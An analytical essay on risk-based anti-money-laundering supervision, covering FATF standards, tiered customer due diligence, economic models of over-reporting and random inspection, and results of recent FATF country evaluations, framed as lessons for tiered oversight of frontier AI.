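# What risk-based anti-money-laundering supervision shows about tiered oversight of frontier AI

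## How risk-based anti-money-laundering supervision works

Money laundering means making criminal proceeds appear to come from a lawful source. A drug dealer or fraudster cannot spend much of this money openly without attracting questions. In the usual account, the launderer puts the money into the financial system, moves it between accounts, companies and countries until it is hard to trace, and then takes it back as something ordinary, such as a loan repayment or the proceeds of a house sale. Nobody knows how much money is laundered. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, put the cost at between 2 and 5% of global GDP (FATF 2012), but this widely quoted range includes the underlying serious crime as well as the laundering.

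Governments see few of these transactions themselves. Banks, estate agents and lawyers see them every day, but they have little reason to volunteer what they notice, since informing on a client can lose them that client and damage their reputation. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, start from the premise that the state must therefore compel private businesses to look for and hand over information that only they hold.

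### Who does what

FATF (2012) describes its Recommendations as a standard that countries should implement through measures adapted to their own circumstances. The Recommendations have no direct legal force. National parliaments turn them into law, and FATF and its regional partner bodies then grade each country on the result.

The law places duties on regulated firms, meaning banks, payment companies, law firms and other businesses that launderers might use. These include the gatekeeper professions (lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company-formation agents), through whom money can enter the financial system. For each sector, the country names a supervisor, a public or professional body that checks whether firms meet their duties. The supervisor might be a central bank for banks and a bar association for lawyers.

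A firm's main duty is customer due diligence. It has to establish who its customer is and, if the customer is a company, which individual ultimately owns or controls it. It also has to learn what the customer wants the account or service for, and then monitor whether the transactions fit that purpose. When staff suspect laundering, the firm files a suspicious transaction report with the country's financial intelligence unit, a national office that analyses such reports and passes the useful ones to police and prosecutors. Investigators still have to find out most of what they learn about a customer themselves, but without the report they might never start investigating.

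### From uniform rules to risk

The first anti-money-laundering laws in most countries used fixed criteria. A typical rule required a bank to report every transaction above a certain amount, whoever made it. Unger and van Waarden acknowledge that such rules had advantages, because every firm faced the same standard and knew when it had complied. But a criminal who knew the threshold could keep each payment just below it, and firms reported large numbers of harmless transactions, at some expense to themselves and to the officials who had to read the reports. The United States moved away from this model in 1996, and many other countries followed in the early 2000s.

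The replacement was the risk-based approach, the principle that controls and supervision should be stricter where assessed risk is higher and lighter where it is lower. According to the Council of Europe's explainer *Risk-based approach*, FATF's 2003 Recommendations applied the approach only in certain circumstances, and its 2012 Recommendations made it an overarching requirement.

Between those dates came the European Union's *Directive 2005/60/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005). Its predecessor of 1991 had obliged financial firms to identify customers, keep records, train staff and report suspicions, with little detail on how. The new directive kept these duties for customers in general but let firms set the extent of their checks "on a risk-sensitive basis". It also wrote lighter and heavier treatment into European law. In June 2007 FATF published its own guidance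 on the risk-based approach, prepared with the banking and securities industries, and in February 2012 it put the approach into Recommendation 1, on which the other Recommendations build. (An amendment of 2025 goes further and requires countries to encourage simplified measures where risk is lower.)

Britain adopted the risk-based approach early. In June 2003 Lord McIntosh of Haringey, answering for the government, told the House of Lords that the regime was meant to be proportionate to risk "in order to minimise the burden on customers" (Hansard, 2003). The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the financial regulator, kept a sourcebook of detailed rules for another three years, then removed them entirely and told firms to design their own risk-based controls. In a press release published by Finextra, *FSA to streamline anti-money laundering requirements*, the regulator's head of financial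 crime, Philip Robinson, denied "going soft on money laundering" and predicted that firms would direct their resources to where they made the most difference. FSA's *Risk-based approach to AML* (2008) dates the change to August 2006 and presents it as part of a wider move towards principles-based regulation.

The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG), the industry body that wrote the accompanying guidance, made the same case to the public in a question-and-answer briefing. JMLSG (2006) promised that ordinary customers would seldom need to produce a utility bill to prove their address, and that firms would "naturally focus more on the 'big fish'". This assumes that firms can recognise a big fish from the information they hold, but a firm that makes lighter checks holds less information. Asked in the same briefing whether publishing the guidance free would help people find a way round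 the regulations, JMLSG replied that anyone could already buy the old version. That was true, but criminals can still study the features that earn a low rating, much as they once studied a threshold.

Supervisors had their own reason to focus on risk, since no inspectorate has enough staff to examine every bank branch and estate agent closely. Dealers in goods are a large and scattered group, and the 2005 directive allowed national authorities to concentrate on the more exposed ones, "in accordance with the principle of risk-based supervision". FATF's *Guidance on Risk-Based Supervision* (2021) makes the point more generally, advising supervisors to allocate their finite resources according to the risks they have identified, without putting an unwarranted burden on lower-risk firms.

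It is doubtful that the change reduced needless reporting. Unger and van Waarden found that reporting in the United States rose after the switch and the quality of the information fell, because firms feared penalties for failing to report. In the Netherlands, where regulators and banks dealt with each other more informally, the number of reports fell and their quality seemed to improve. The evidence on quality is indirect because it rests largely on the relative number of convictions, which depends on prosecutors as well as banks. Still, the contrast suggests that the risk-based approach differs between countries in both practice and effect.

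### The chain of judgements

In a risk-based system, several bodies judge risk one after another, and each uses the work of the others. FATF applies the approach to which businesses the regime covers, how those businesses carry out their duties, and how closely supervisors watch them. The line between covered and uncovered activities is the regime's perimeter.

Risk-based supervision begins with a national risk assessment. Ministries, police, supervisors and the financial intelligence unit share what they know and judge which crimes generate the most money and which sectors launderers use to move it. A country may use the assessment to exempt an activity from anti-money-laundering rules or to extend the rules to an activity they don't yet cover.

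Each supervisor then rates the sectors and individual firms it oversees. According to FATF's chapter on this step, *What is the scope and purpose of supervisory risk assessments?* (2021), the assessment has to cover threat, vulnerability and consequence: roughly, who is trying to launder money, what weaknesses they can exploit, and how much harm follows if they succeed. The result determines how much attention a firm gets. A bank rated high-risk might be inspected on site every year, while one rated low-risk fills in a questionnaire. FATF also distinguishes full supervision from a "system for monitoring", which usually involves no regular cycle of inspections and reacts more to risks that have already materialised. Its standards permit this lighter regime for lawyers, accountants, estate agents and most other non-financial businesses, but not casinos, although many countries supervise the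 riskier of these professions more closely.

The regulated firm assesses its own business. It considers what it sells, to whom, in which countries and through what channels, and uses this to build a method for rating customers. Many banks use a points score. The firm largely decides how to weigh the factors. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, observed in its guidance that neither governments nor institutions had agreed on a method. Under the 2005 directive, the type of customer, relationship, product and transaction all counted, and the firm had to be able to show its supervisor that the extent of its checks suited the risk.

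The customer's rating places them in a risk tier, which sets the level of scrutiny they receive. Standard due diligence consists of the checks already described, and enhanced due diligence adds to them. For a foreign politician, for example, the European Union required a bank to obtain senior management's approval, establish where the customer's wealth came from, and monitor the account more closely. It also required extra measures for customers who had never appeared in person and for foreign banks seeking an account through which to make payments for their own clients.

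Simplified due diligence reduces the checks a bank must make on a customer, and the EU's 2005 directive removed nearly all of them. A bank dealing with another supervised bank did not have to carry out the usual identification or monitoring. Governments could extend the same exemption to listed companies, domestic public authorities, and small products such as a life insurance policy with an annual premium of no more than €1,000. The bank only had to gather enough information to establish that the customer qualified. A suspicion of laundering restored the duty to make checks, whatever the exemption, but a bank that does not monitor a customer has fewer occasions to become suspicious. The EU ended these automatic exemptions in a successor directive of 2015, and simplified checks today usually mean fewer documents, less frequent reviews and a higher threshold for computer alerts.

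Information about risk passes up from firms to supervisors as well as down. FATF expects supervisors to take account of firms' own risk assessments. Unger and van Waarden call this a "double risk assessment", in which the bank judges whether a transaction is suspicious and a state inspector then judges how far to trust the bank's judgement. They compare it to letting pedestrians decide when it is safe to cross on a red light, while police stand near the school when children leave. The arrangement works well if supervisors know where the risks are greatest.

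### One customer, from top to bottom

Orlin Flooring is an invented company in an invented country. It says it imports wooden flooring and expects to turn over about €40,000 a month. Its registered owner is a local resident with a clean record, but a fraud ring controls the company and plans to use it to send victims' savings abroad.

The country's latest national risk assessment rates cash-heavy businesses and foreign officials as high risk. It rates small domestic trading companies as low risk because police have brought few cases against them. The banking supervisor feeds these ratings into its own model. Orlin's bank serves tens of thousands of small trading companies and hardly any foreign clients, so the model scores it as a lower-risk bank, and the supervisor plans to inspect it once in five years.

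The bank also draws on the national assessment when it gives small trading companies a low starting score. Nothing about Orlin raises that score, because the owner comes to the branch in person with a passport, the company is domestic, and it handles no cash. The bank therefore applies simplified checks. It does not ask for supplier contracts, it schedules the next review in five years, and it sets its software to flag payments above €100,000 rather than the €25,000 used for standard customers.

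Over the following year, the victims pay in sums of €30,000 to €60,000, and the company sends the money on to two "suppliers" overseas. Its turnover far exceeds the €40,000 a month the owner declared, but the software only checks for large single payments and raises no alert. No one at the bank files a suspicious transaction report. When the ministry prepares the next national risk assessment, it finds few reports about small trading companies and even fewer prosecutions, so it again rates these companies low-risk.

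Only the criminals in this example broke any rules, but the others did not have to repeat the original mistake. The supervisor could have checked a sample of low-rated files, and an alert clerk might have wondered why a flooring importer had so many private individuals among its customers. But agreeing with the national assessment takes little effort and is easy to defend. FATF lists a mismatch between a supervisor's assessment and the national one among the common difficulties that supervisors should address, which is sensible when the national assessment is right.

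The ministry, the supervisor and the bank are less likely to all make the same mistake if they assess risk independently. Suppose each has a 30% chance of wrongly rating small trading companies as low risk. If they judge independently, all three will be wrong together about 3% of the time. If the supervisor and the bank adopt the ministry's rating, all three will be wrong 30% of the time. Real systems lie somewhere between the two. A rating can also be too high. If the national assessment had overrated the danger from small importers, an honest flooring company would have faced months of questions or been turned down by a bank.

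### Three charges

There are three objections to this design. The first is that it misses new or rare risks. Ratings draw on detected cases, and an undetected laundering method provides none. Tail risk, the risk of a rare but extremely harmful event, is similarly hard to rate, because a long period without incidents looks much the same whether the danger is absent or just rare.

Critics can also object that the system rewards paperwork over safety. A bank can show an inspector a completed risk assessment and a file with every box filled in, but not the laundering it prevented. FATF has seen this danger among supervisors, and its 2021 guidance urged countries to move beyond a "tick-box approach". Unger and van Waarden suspected that discretion might not last in any case, since litigation could lead courts to replace it with precise rules of their own.

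The remaining criticism concerns displacement, the movement of an activity to a place, firm or method that is watched less. In 2005, European legislators extended the directive to life insurance intermediaries and to firms that set up companies and trusts because they assumed that tighter controls in the financial sector had already sent launderers looking for alternatives. The boundary between two risk tiers can displace laundering just as the outer limit of regulation can, if criminals can tell which tier they are in.

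Uniform rules are vulnerable to all of this too, as the launderers showed by keeping their payments under the reporting threshold. Sorting by risk should therefore be judged by whether it does better or worse than the alternatives. Rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, also sort by risk. They give some models and developers heavier duties than others, based on signs of danger such as the amount of computation used in training or the abilities a model shows in tests.

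## Theory: when sorting by risk helps and when it fails

### The case for concentrating inspections

Regulators short of staff have always had to choose which firms to inspect, as Black and Baldwin (2010) observe in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*. A risk-based framework makes that choice explicit and systematic. Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues describe an approach that seeks to limit only the harms that exceed an acceptable level, judged by their likelihood and severity, rather than to prevent all harm. In Britain, the Treasury-sponsored Hampton Review of 2005 recommended that every regulator take a risk-based approach to enforcement.

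Sorting firms by risk can make inspections much more productive, even when the ratings are fairly poor. Suppose a supervisor oversees 1,000 firms, can make 100 inspections a year, and never misses a case at a firm it inspects. It puts 100 firms in a high tier and 900 in a low tier. Twenty of the high-tier firms and nine of the low-tier firms are hiding a serious laundering case. Inspecting every high-tier firm finds 20 of the 29 cases, while inspecting 100 firms chosen at random from all 1,000 finds about three. The ratings make each inspection about seven times as productive, although four in five high-tier firms are clean and almost a third of the cases are in the low tier.

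Inspections should go where each prevents the most harm, which may not be where the risk is highest. Black and Baldwin illustrate this with two hypothetical companies. Millco poses 80 units of risk and has a single site and organised, cooperative managers, so £5,000 of enforcement work cuts its risk to 20. Scatterco poses 90 units, but it has many sites and disorganised managers, so the same £5,000 only cuts its risk to 70. A regulator that spends the £5,000 on Scatterco because its risk is higher removes 20 units of risk instead of the 60 it could have removed at Millco.

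Black and Baldwin would therefore assess a firm's responsiveness separately from its risk. Giving stubborn firms a higher risk score sends inspectors where they achieve least, while giving them a lower one gives firms a reason to be stubborn. But regulators can seldom predict how much an intervention will achieve, especially when the harm is rare.

### What the bank knows

All this assumes that the supervisor has decent information, much of which belongs to the firms. Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro (2008) examined the incentives this creates under the EU's 2005 directive in *The Risk Based Approach in the New European Anti-Money Laundering Legislation*. They accept that launderers can game fixed rules, but a bank that designs its own controls also gains an opportunity to game them.

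In Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro's model, the number of useful reports a bank files depends on its own effort and on how crude the launderers' methods are. The bank knows both, while the government sees only the number of reports. When the launderers are easy to spot, the bank can make little effort, file a modest number of useful reports and claim that the launderers were sophisticated. They consider this temptation "clearly greater" under a risk-based regime, which is plausible, but they assert it without modelling the two regimes side by side.

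The proposed remedy is a supervisor who investigates banks that file few useful reports and fines those that had no excuse. The supervisor's judgement is imperfect, and is worth paying for only if the possible fine is large enough. The fine required rises steeply as the supervisor's accuracy falls towards chance. Within limits, a government can therefore choose between skilled supervision and heavy fines. A supervisor who relies on the bank's own account of its risks is badly placed to provide skilled supervision, which makes heavy fines more tempting.

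### The crying-wolf model

Heavy fines can backfire, however. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models a bank that responds to them by reporting so much that its reports are no longer informative.

The bank in the model can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transaction is laundering. It then decides whether to file a report, which costs more money. The police see whether the bank filed a report, but not how suspicious the bank was, and decide how hard to investigate. The bank is fined if they prosecute a transaction it didn't report, but it isn't fined for reporting an innocent customer.

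Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 transactions are laundering, and that a bank's monitoring correctly classifies 90% of both the laundering and the legitimate transactions. It will flag 1,080 transactions, of which 90 are laundering. If the bank reports only the flagged transactions, one report in twelve will be about a real case, which is a useful lead for the police. If it reports all 10,000, only one in a hundred will be, and the reports won't help the police decide which transactions to investigate.

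The size of the fine determines which of these happens. Suppose monitoring costs €10 per transaction, a report costs €100, and the police successfully prosecute one in ten of the laundering cases that go unreported. If the fine is below about €23,000, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all. Between that and about €890,000, it monitors and reports only what looks suspicious. Above that, it reports everything, because about one in 900 transactions that look clean is laundering, and the expected fine for leaving such a transaction unreported is more than the €100 cost of a report.

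Takáts finds that the police prosecute no more laundering in this last situation than they would if the bank did nothing. Society is worse off because the monitoring and filing still cost money. He recommends lower fines, perhaps combined with a fee for each report to discourage needless ones. He also concludes that the fine should *fall* as laundering becomes more harmful, because police put more effort into investigating more harmful crimes, so a bank that stays silent already runs a greater risk of exposure. The argument depends on reports being crude. If banks could convey how confident they were, or if police could rank reports well, extra filings would do less damage.

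American figures partly fit the model. Banks' suspicious activity reports (the American name for suspicious transaction reports) grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Fines were also rising. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, but this is weak evidence that the reports had become less informative, because prosecutors had other priorities after September 2001.

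Filing has since grown enormously. American firms submitted a record of more than 4.1 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Whether they are useful depends partly on how one counts. According to official figures in ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025), more than 87% of the prosecutions that tax investigators recommended had a related filing, though these filings include routine reports of large cash payments. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the regime, notes that only 11.7% of the tax authority's investigations began with a suspicious activity report. The two figures are compatible because a filing may help an investigation that began for another reason.

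Evidence from Italy is mixed. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) studied the years after the country switched to a risk-based regime and concluded that banks probably filed more false alarms but missed fewer real cases. The second conclusion is inferred from the paper's model, because nobody can count missed cases directly. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections and found that inspections led to more reports, and not just more bad ones. So pressure on banks doesn't have to produce useless reports, at least when it comes from inspections.

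The same lopsided incentive can spoil risk ratings. An official who is blamed for a low rating that turns out wrong, but hears no complaint about a needless high one, will tend to rate firms up. In the example of 1,000 firms, suppose officials promote 400 low-tier firms to the high tier with no insight into which ones deserve it. The high tier then contains 500 firms and about 24 cases. If the supervisor spreads its 100 inspections at random over the enlarged tier, it finds about five cases, down from 20.

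### Blind spots and self-protection

Officials can also become too attached to their existing ratings, which Black and Baldwin call "model myopia". A risk framework contains the warning signs that seemed important when it was written. Officials who stick to it are safe from criticism, so they have little reason to pursue a danger it leaves out. Comparing this year's scores with last year's won't expose the problem, because both come from the same framework.

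Ratings also depend on judgements that supervisors make badly. When some regulators checked their old assessments, they found that staff had overrated the quality of firms' management and controls by about 30%. This matters most for firms that owe their low rating to good management. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012) distinguishes these from firms that could do little harm even if badly run. A change of manager can turn a well-run firm into a dangerous one between reviews. Small risks can also add up. One farm's effluent hardly affects a river, but thousands of farms can pollute it while each keeps its low score.

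The same article observes that "low risk" in practice means "low priority". A regulator may define only as many high risks as it has the staff to manage. The size of the high-risk tier then depends on the budget as much as on the danger. This is a sensible way to organise work, but it is a poor guide to how safe the remaining firms are.

The sociologist and accounting scholar Michael Power is more suspicious of risk management as a whole. *The risk management of everything* argues that organisations increasingly manage risk to protect themselves as well as the public. Black and Baldwin found some of this defensiveness among regulators, where managers had promoted the risk-based approach by telling staff that following it would make them immune from criticism. *The risk management of nothing* (Power 2009), a later article on company-wide risk management, argues that such systems cope poorly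 with the ways organisations depend on each other, and that the security they offer is at worst "illusory".

Self-protective regulators don't always neglect rare disasters. Black and Baldwin take an example from *The risks of risk-based regulation* (Rothstein, Irving and colleagues, 2006), in which a rail regulator worries more about crashes with many deaths than about common small accidents that together kill at least as many people, because only the crashes ruin its reputation. Rare events that everyone can picture may therefore get too much attention, while those nobody has thought of get none.

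Other evidence supports risk-based supervision. Australia and Canada had well-developed versions of it, and their banks came through 2007–9 far better than Britain's, whose failures many people blamed on this approach. Black and Baldwin's 2012 article cites studies suggesting that longer gaps between inspections make little difference to how well firms comply. Where that is true, leaving the low tier mostly alone does little harm.

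### Displacement and random inspection

In the earlier example of a supervisor with 1,000 firms, launderers might notice where the inspectors go. If ten of the 20 cases in the high tier move to low-tier firms, the high tier has ten cases left and the low tier has 19. The tiered plan then finds ten cases. The supervisor could respond by moving 20 of its inspections to randomly chosen low-tier firms. The 80 remaining high-tier inspections would find eight cases on average and the 20 random ones about 0.4, for a total of about 8.4.

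That is fewer than ten, so a supervisor who only wants to find as many cases as possible this year should keep the plan unchanged. A high-tier inspection still has a 10% chance of finding a case, compared with about 2% for a low-tier inspection. More than 17 of the original 20 cases would have to move to the low tier before an inspection there became more likely to find one.

The random inspections have about a 35% chance of catching at least one low-tier case in the year, and about an 88% chance over five years if the cases stay where they are and the supervisor draws a new sample each year. The purely tiered plan has no chance of catching one. Under that plan, the supervisor would also see its case count fall from 20 to ten and could easily conclude that laundering had halved. Finding even one case in a low-tier firm gives the supervisor a reason to ask what the ratings have missed.

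Random inspections can also deter offenders. Game theorists call this an inspection game, in which one player chooses where to look, the other chooses where to offend, and each tries to anticipate the other. Predictable inspections are easy to avoid. Suppose a launderer stands to lose ten times as much if caught as he gains if he gets away with it. He will give up once his chance of being caught exceeds one in eleven. Inspecting 100 of 1,000 firms at random gives him a one-in-ten chance of being caught whichever firm he uses, so it deters him. The tiered plan makes capture certain at 100 firms, which is much more than deterrence requires, and impossible at the other 900.

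This result depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty were only five times the gain, he would give up only if his chance of capture were at least one in six, and the lottery would deter nobody. The supervisor would then do better to concentrate on firms whose illicit customers can't easily go elsewhere. Between these extremes, it often makes sense to inspect high-tier firms frequently and give all other firms a small chance of inspection.

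The results change again if some cases do more harm than others. If one of the original nine low-tier cases does 100 units of harm and the other 28 cases do one unit each, the total is 128 units. The table shows the average result of each plan, assuming that finding a case prevents its harm.

| Plan for 100 inspections | Cases found before the move | Cases found after the move | Harm prevented before the move | Harm prevented after the move |
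|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All in the high tier | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 80 in the high tier, 20 random in the low tier | 16.2 | 8.4 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| All random across both tiers | 2.9 | 2.9 | 12.8 | 12.8 |

Before any launderers move, tiering is the best of the three plans, even with a potential catastrophe in the low tier. The large case would have to do about 172 times the usual harm for a low-tier inspection to be worth as much as a high-tier one. After the launderers move, that threshold falls to about 72 times the usual harm, so both plans with random inspections do better than tiering.

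These averages make random inspection look slightly better than it is. Twenty inspections among 900 firms have about a 2% chance of reaching the firm that would cause the catastrophe in a given year, and about an 11% chance over five years. In most runs of the example, the supervisor catches fewer ordinary cases and the catastrophe still happens. A supervisor that seriously fears such an event needs safeguards at every firm, or a way to identify which low-tier firms could cause one.

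The example also makes the supervisor's job easier than it would be in practice. Inspections all cost the same, the tiers stay the same size, and the reader knows how many cases each tier contains, which a real supervisor would have to find out. The most generous assumption is that inspectors never miss a case. If they overlooked half the low-tier cases they came across, the 35% chance of a discovery would fall to about 19%.

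The Hampton Review favored targeting but said that regulation "should always include a small element of random inspection" to check the ratings. Black and Baldwin agree that random inspection can uncover new risks, provided inspectors also set aside their usual framework. An inspector who uses the standard checklist at a randomly chosen firm will mostly find the kinds of problems it already covers.

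## What FATF's reviews of countries found

The largest body of evidence on how well supervisors sort firms by risk in practice comes from mutual evaluations. In these reviews, officials from several governments assess another country's anti-money-laundering system for FATF or one of its nine regional partners. The fourth round began in 2013, and the fifth is now under way.

### How a mutual evaluation works

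The country under review first sends the assessors its laws and regulations, and statistics, case examples and other evidence of how its agencies apply those laws and regulations. The assessors study this material, decide which areas need the closest attention, then visit for two or three weeks to question ministries, police, supervisors and private firms. The team that visited Canada in November 2025 included specialists from Sri Lanka, Italy, Hong Kong, Japan, Ireland, Australia and the United Kingdom, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial crime auditors visit Canada after record bank fine*.

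After the visit, the team drafts a report and proposes ratings, which the country can dispute. FATF's plenary, the regular meeting of its members, then discusses and adopts the report. FATF (2026) announced in June 2026 that the plenary had adopted Canada's report, which came out at the end of September after a further review for quality and consistency.

Each report has two sets of ratings. Forty technical compliance ratings, from compliant to non-compliant, record whether the country has the laws and powers that each Recommendation requires. Eleven effectiveness ratings record how far its system achieves the results that FATF calls Immediate Outcomes. The effectiveness labels sound more favourable than their definitions. FATF (2022) explains in its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* that "substantial" means a country still needs moderate improvements,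 and "moderate" means it needs major ones. FATF therefore treats only high and substantial ratings as good enough.

The country then reports back on its progress, more often if its results were poor. FATF can also place a country with serious weaknesses on a public list, usually called the grey list. In the fourth round, a country became a candidate if, for example, it received low ratings on 6 of the 11 outcomes or unsatisfactory ratings on 20 of the 40 Recommendations. By 2022, FATF had publicly named more than 80 countries, and more than 60 of them had made the reforms needed to leave the process.

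Fourth-round follow-up reports could raise a country's ratings for its laws, but its effectiveness ratings normally stayed the same until the next full evaluation. For Canada and the United States, that meant a wait of ten years. A government that wanted better ratings soon therefore had more reason to pass a law than to train inspectors.

### Better laws than results

FATF's 2022 report covers the 120 countries evaluated by the end of 2021. It gives satisfactory compliance with the Recommendations as 76%, compared with 36% in 2012. The report describes these figures as shares of countries, but its chart shows average ratings across all 40 Recommendations, so the 76% doesn't mean that three quarters of countries had satisfactory laws in every area. On the same kind of average, only 21% of effectiveness ratings were high or substantial.

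Part of the gap between laws and results comes from how FATF compiled the figures. It updated the ratings for laws to include improvements made after each evaluation, but took the effectiveness ratings from the original reports. On Recommendation 1, which sets out the risk-based approach, the share of countries with a satisfactory rating rose from just over half in the original reports to 75% after follow-up.

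An adjustment of that size would not close the gap between supervisors' legal powers and their effectiveness. Almost 90% of countries had given their supervisors adequate legal powers, but only 10% had effective supervision. Results for prevention by private firms were worse, with 97% of countries rated low or moderate. No country received the top rating, and the few rated "substantial" were all outside FATF's membership.

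Members did much better on the first step of the risk-based approach than on later ones. More than 80% were rated high or substantial for understanding their national risks and coordinating a response, but only 17% were for supervision, and none were for prevention by firms. If good national risk assessments reliably led to good supervision, and good supervision to careful firms, these figures should be much closer together. Changing the habits of thousands of firms may simply be harder than coordinating a few ministries, but the figures are still a reason not to treat a sound national assessment as evidence that the rest of the system works.

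FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach to passing laws without looking at results, and it made the same complaint about firms' checks on their customers. These complaints strongly support the claim that the system rewards paperwork, because FATF designed the system and has an interest in presenting it well.

A more charitable explanation is that the countries had only just begun. In a sample of 59 evaluations, more than half of the countries were carrying out their first national risk assessment. Nearly two thirds had finished their latest one within a year of the assessors' visit, and about a third of those had finished within six months of it. Supervisors could hardly have reorganised their inspections around such a recent assessment. The timing also suggests that many governments wrote the assessment because the assessors were coming. Both explanations can be true,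 since a risk assessment written for an evaluation may still prove useful later.

### What supervisors did with their risk assessments

Two FATF publications give easily confused percentages for risk-based supervision, both from samples of 59 evaluations. FATF's 2021 guidance reports that 24% of financial supervisors and 7% of non-financial supervisors had carried out an updated risk assessment. The 2022 report separately measures how many supervisors based their inspections on risk, which the 2021 figures don't show. It also gives a figure of 24%, but for the share of non-financial supervisors with a strong understanding of risk.

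| What the figure counts | Financial supervisors | Non-financial supervisors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Had carried out an updated risk assessment (2021 guidance) | 24% | 7% |
| Understood risks well or very well (2022 report) | 60% | 24% |
| Applied risk-based supervision to a large extent (2022 report) | 17% | 3% |

Many of the financial supervisors that assessors credited with a good understanding of risk had no up-to-date written assessment of it. So assessors were looking at more than documents, though they may also have been generous to supervisors who could talk fluently about risk. Supervisors had more trouble turning that understanding into inspections. 42% of financial supervisors applied the risk-based approach to "some extent", and nearly half of non-financial supervisors didn't apply it at all.

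Firms also understood their risks better than they managed them. Banks had a good understanding of their risks in 64% of the sampled countries, but took good measures against them in only 40%. For lawyers and notaries, the figures were 6% and 2%. Banks were the only group that usually reported suspicious transactions in line with the country's risks, doing so in 72% of countries, compared with 10% for estate agents.

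The 2021 guidance attributes part of the weakness among non-financial supervisors to inexperience, since many were new to the job. Some also had to cover large numbers of very different businesses with few staff, or shared the work with other agencies under overlapping mandates. The businesses themselves often didn't understand their duties. FATF found that supervisors with more resources and better tools could largely overcome these difficulties and adequately supervise both financial and non-financial businesses.

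The supervisors with the fewest resources seem to have been the worst at risk-based supervision, even though a shortage of staff is one of the main arguments for it. Rating hundreds of firms and keeping the ratings current takes data and experienced people. A poorly funded supervisor may get more from a simple rule, such as visiting every company-formation agent once every few years, than from a risk model it can't maintain. But FATF's evaluations did not compare the two approaches, so they don't show which works better for such a supervisor.

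### The fifth round

FATF responded to the fourth-round results by promising shorter gaps between evaluations and more attention to each country's main risks. It also regrouped two of its measures by sector. In the fourth round, Immediate Outcome 3 covered supervision in every regulated sector, and Immediate Outcome 4 covered the preventive checks carried out by firms in those sectors. In the fifth round, Outcome 3 covers financial and crypto firms and their supervisors, while Outcome 4 covers the gatekeeper professions and other non-financial businesses, such as casinos, and their supervisors.

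The scores from the two rounds don't form a trend, because the definitions of Outcomes 3 and 4 changed between them. Under the old definitions, a country with careful, well-supervised banks and careless, badly supervised lawyers might have been rated moderate on both outcomes, because each covered both sectors. Under the new definitions, the same country could be rated substantial on Outcome 3 and low on Outcome 4 without anyone having changed their behaviour. A rise on Outcome 3 is therefore no evidence that supervision has improved.

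The table below combines the seven countries in the ratings list that FATF (2026) updated on 26 May with the later results for Canada and the United States. (FATF adopted Türkiye's report at the same plenary as Canada's.)

| Country | Report date | Financial sector (Outcome 3) | Non-financial sector (Outcome 4) | Ownership transparency (Outcome 5) | High or substantial outcomes, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
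| Belgium | December 2025 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | 2 |
| Malaysia | December 2025 | Substantial | Moderate | Moderate | 6 |
| Serbia | December 2025 | Substantial | Moderate | Substantial | 7 |
| Latvia | February 2026 | Substantial | Moderate | High | 10 |
| Austria | April 2026 | Substantial | Moderate | High | 3 |
| Italy | April 2026 | Substantial | Moderate | Moderate | 8 |
| Singapore | May 2026 | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | 7 |
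| Canada | September 2026 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | 6 |
| United States | December 2026 | High or substantial | Low | Low | 9 |

Seven of the nine countries received a rating of at least "substantial" for the financial sector, but only Singapore did for the non-financial sector. Nine countries, most of them fairly rich, can't represent the whole world. But the same imbalance appears in countries as different as Latvia and Malaysia, and it matches what assessors found in the fourth-round sample.

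All seven countries on the May list were compliant or largely compliant on Recommendation 28, which covers the regulation and supervision of non-financial businesses, but six of them still needed major improvements in practice. Missing legislation therefore doesn't explain most of these moderate ratings. Launderers whom banks turn away may go to gatekeepers in these six countries instead, but a weak rating shows only that they have the opportunity, not whether they have used it.

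Singapore's result shows that a country can supervise gatekeepers better. It was also rated substantial for understanding its risks, international cooperation and the use of financial intelligence, but only moderate for investigating and prosecuting money laundering and for preventing the misuse of companies and trusts. Good supervision of the people who set up companies therefore didn't guarantee good information about who owned them. Singapore is a small state with a powerful central administration, so a large federal country may struggle to copy its methods.

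Canada did less well. FATF's *Canada* (2026) lists moderate ratings for both sectors and only partial compliance with the Recommendations on supervising them. Canadian regulators have a good reputation for risk-based supervision of banks' financial soundness, and Black and Baldwin cited this in favour of the approach. That skill evidently doesn't carry over automatically to supervision against money laundering, where an institution can profit from the customers who cause the harm.

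The last column of the table is a poor guide to how safe a country is. Austria has three good ratings and no low ones, while the United States has nine good ratings and two low ones. A count gives every outcome the same weight, regardless of how much illicit money a weakness in that area might let through.

### The United States

FATF (2026) published its evaluation of the United States on 1 December, after assessors visited in March and the plenary adopted the evaluation in October. Pycraft (2026), in a critical commentary titled *FATF US evaluation 2026*, quotes the evaluation as calling the American system "mature and highly capable". Assessors gave high or substantial ratings on nine outcomes and praised the country's financial intelligence, law enforcement, asset recovery, sanctions and core supervision of financial firms. They rated the country compliant or largely compliant on 30 of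 the 40 Recommendations.

The two low ratings concern the non-financial sector and the ownership of companies. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) identifies the same weaknesses. American lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company-formation agents still have no comprehensive anti-money-laundering duties. Better risk ratings wouldn't fix this, because the regime doesn't fully cover these professions. A supervisor that wrongly puts a law firm in its low-risk tier can correct the mistake after a random inspection, but most American law firms have no anti-money-laundering supervisor to inspect them.

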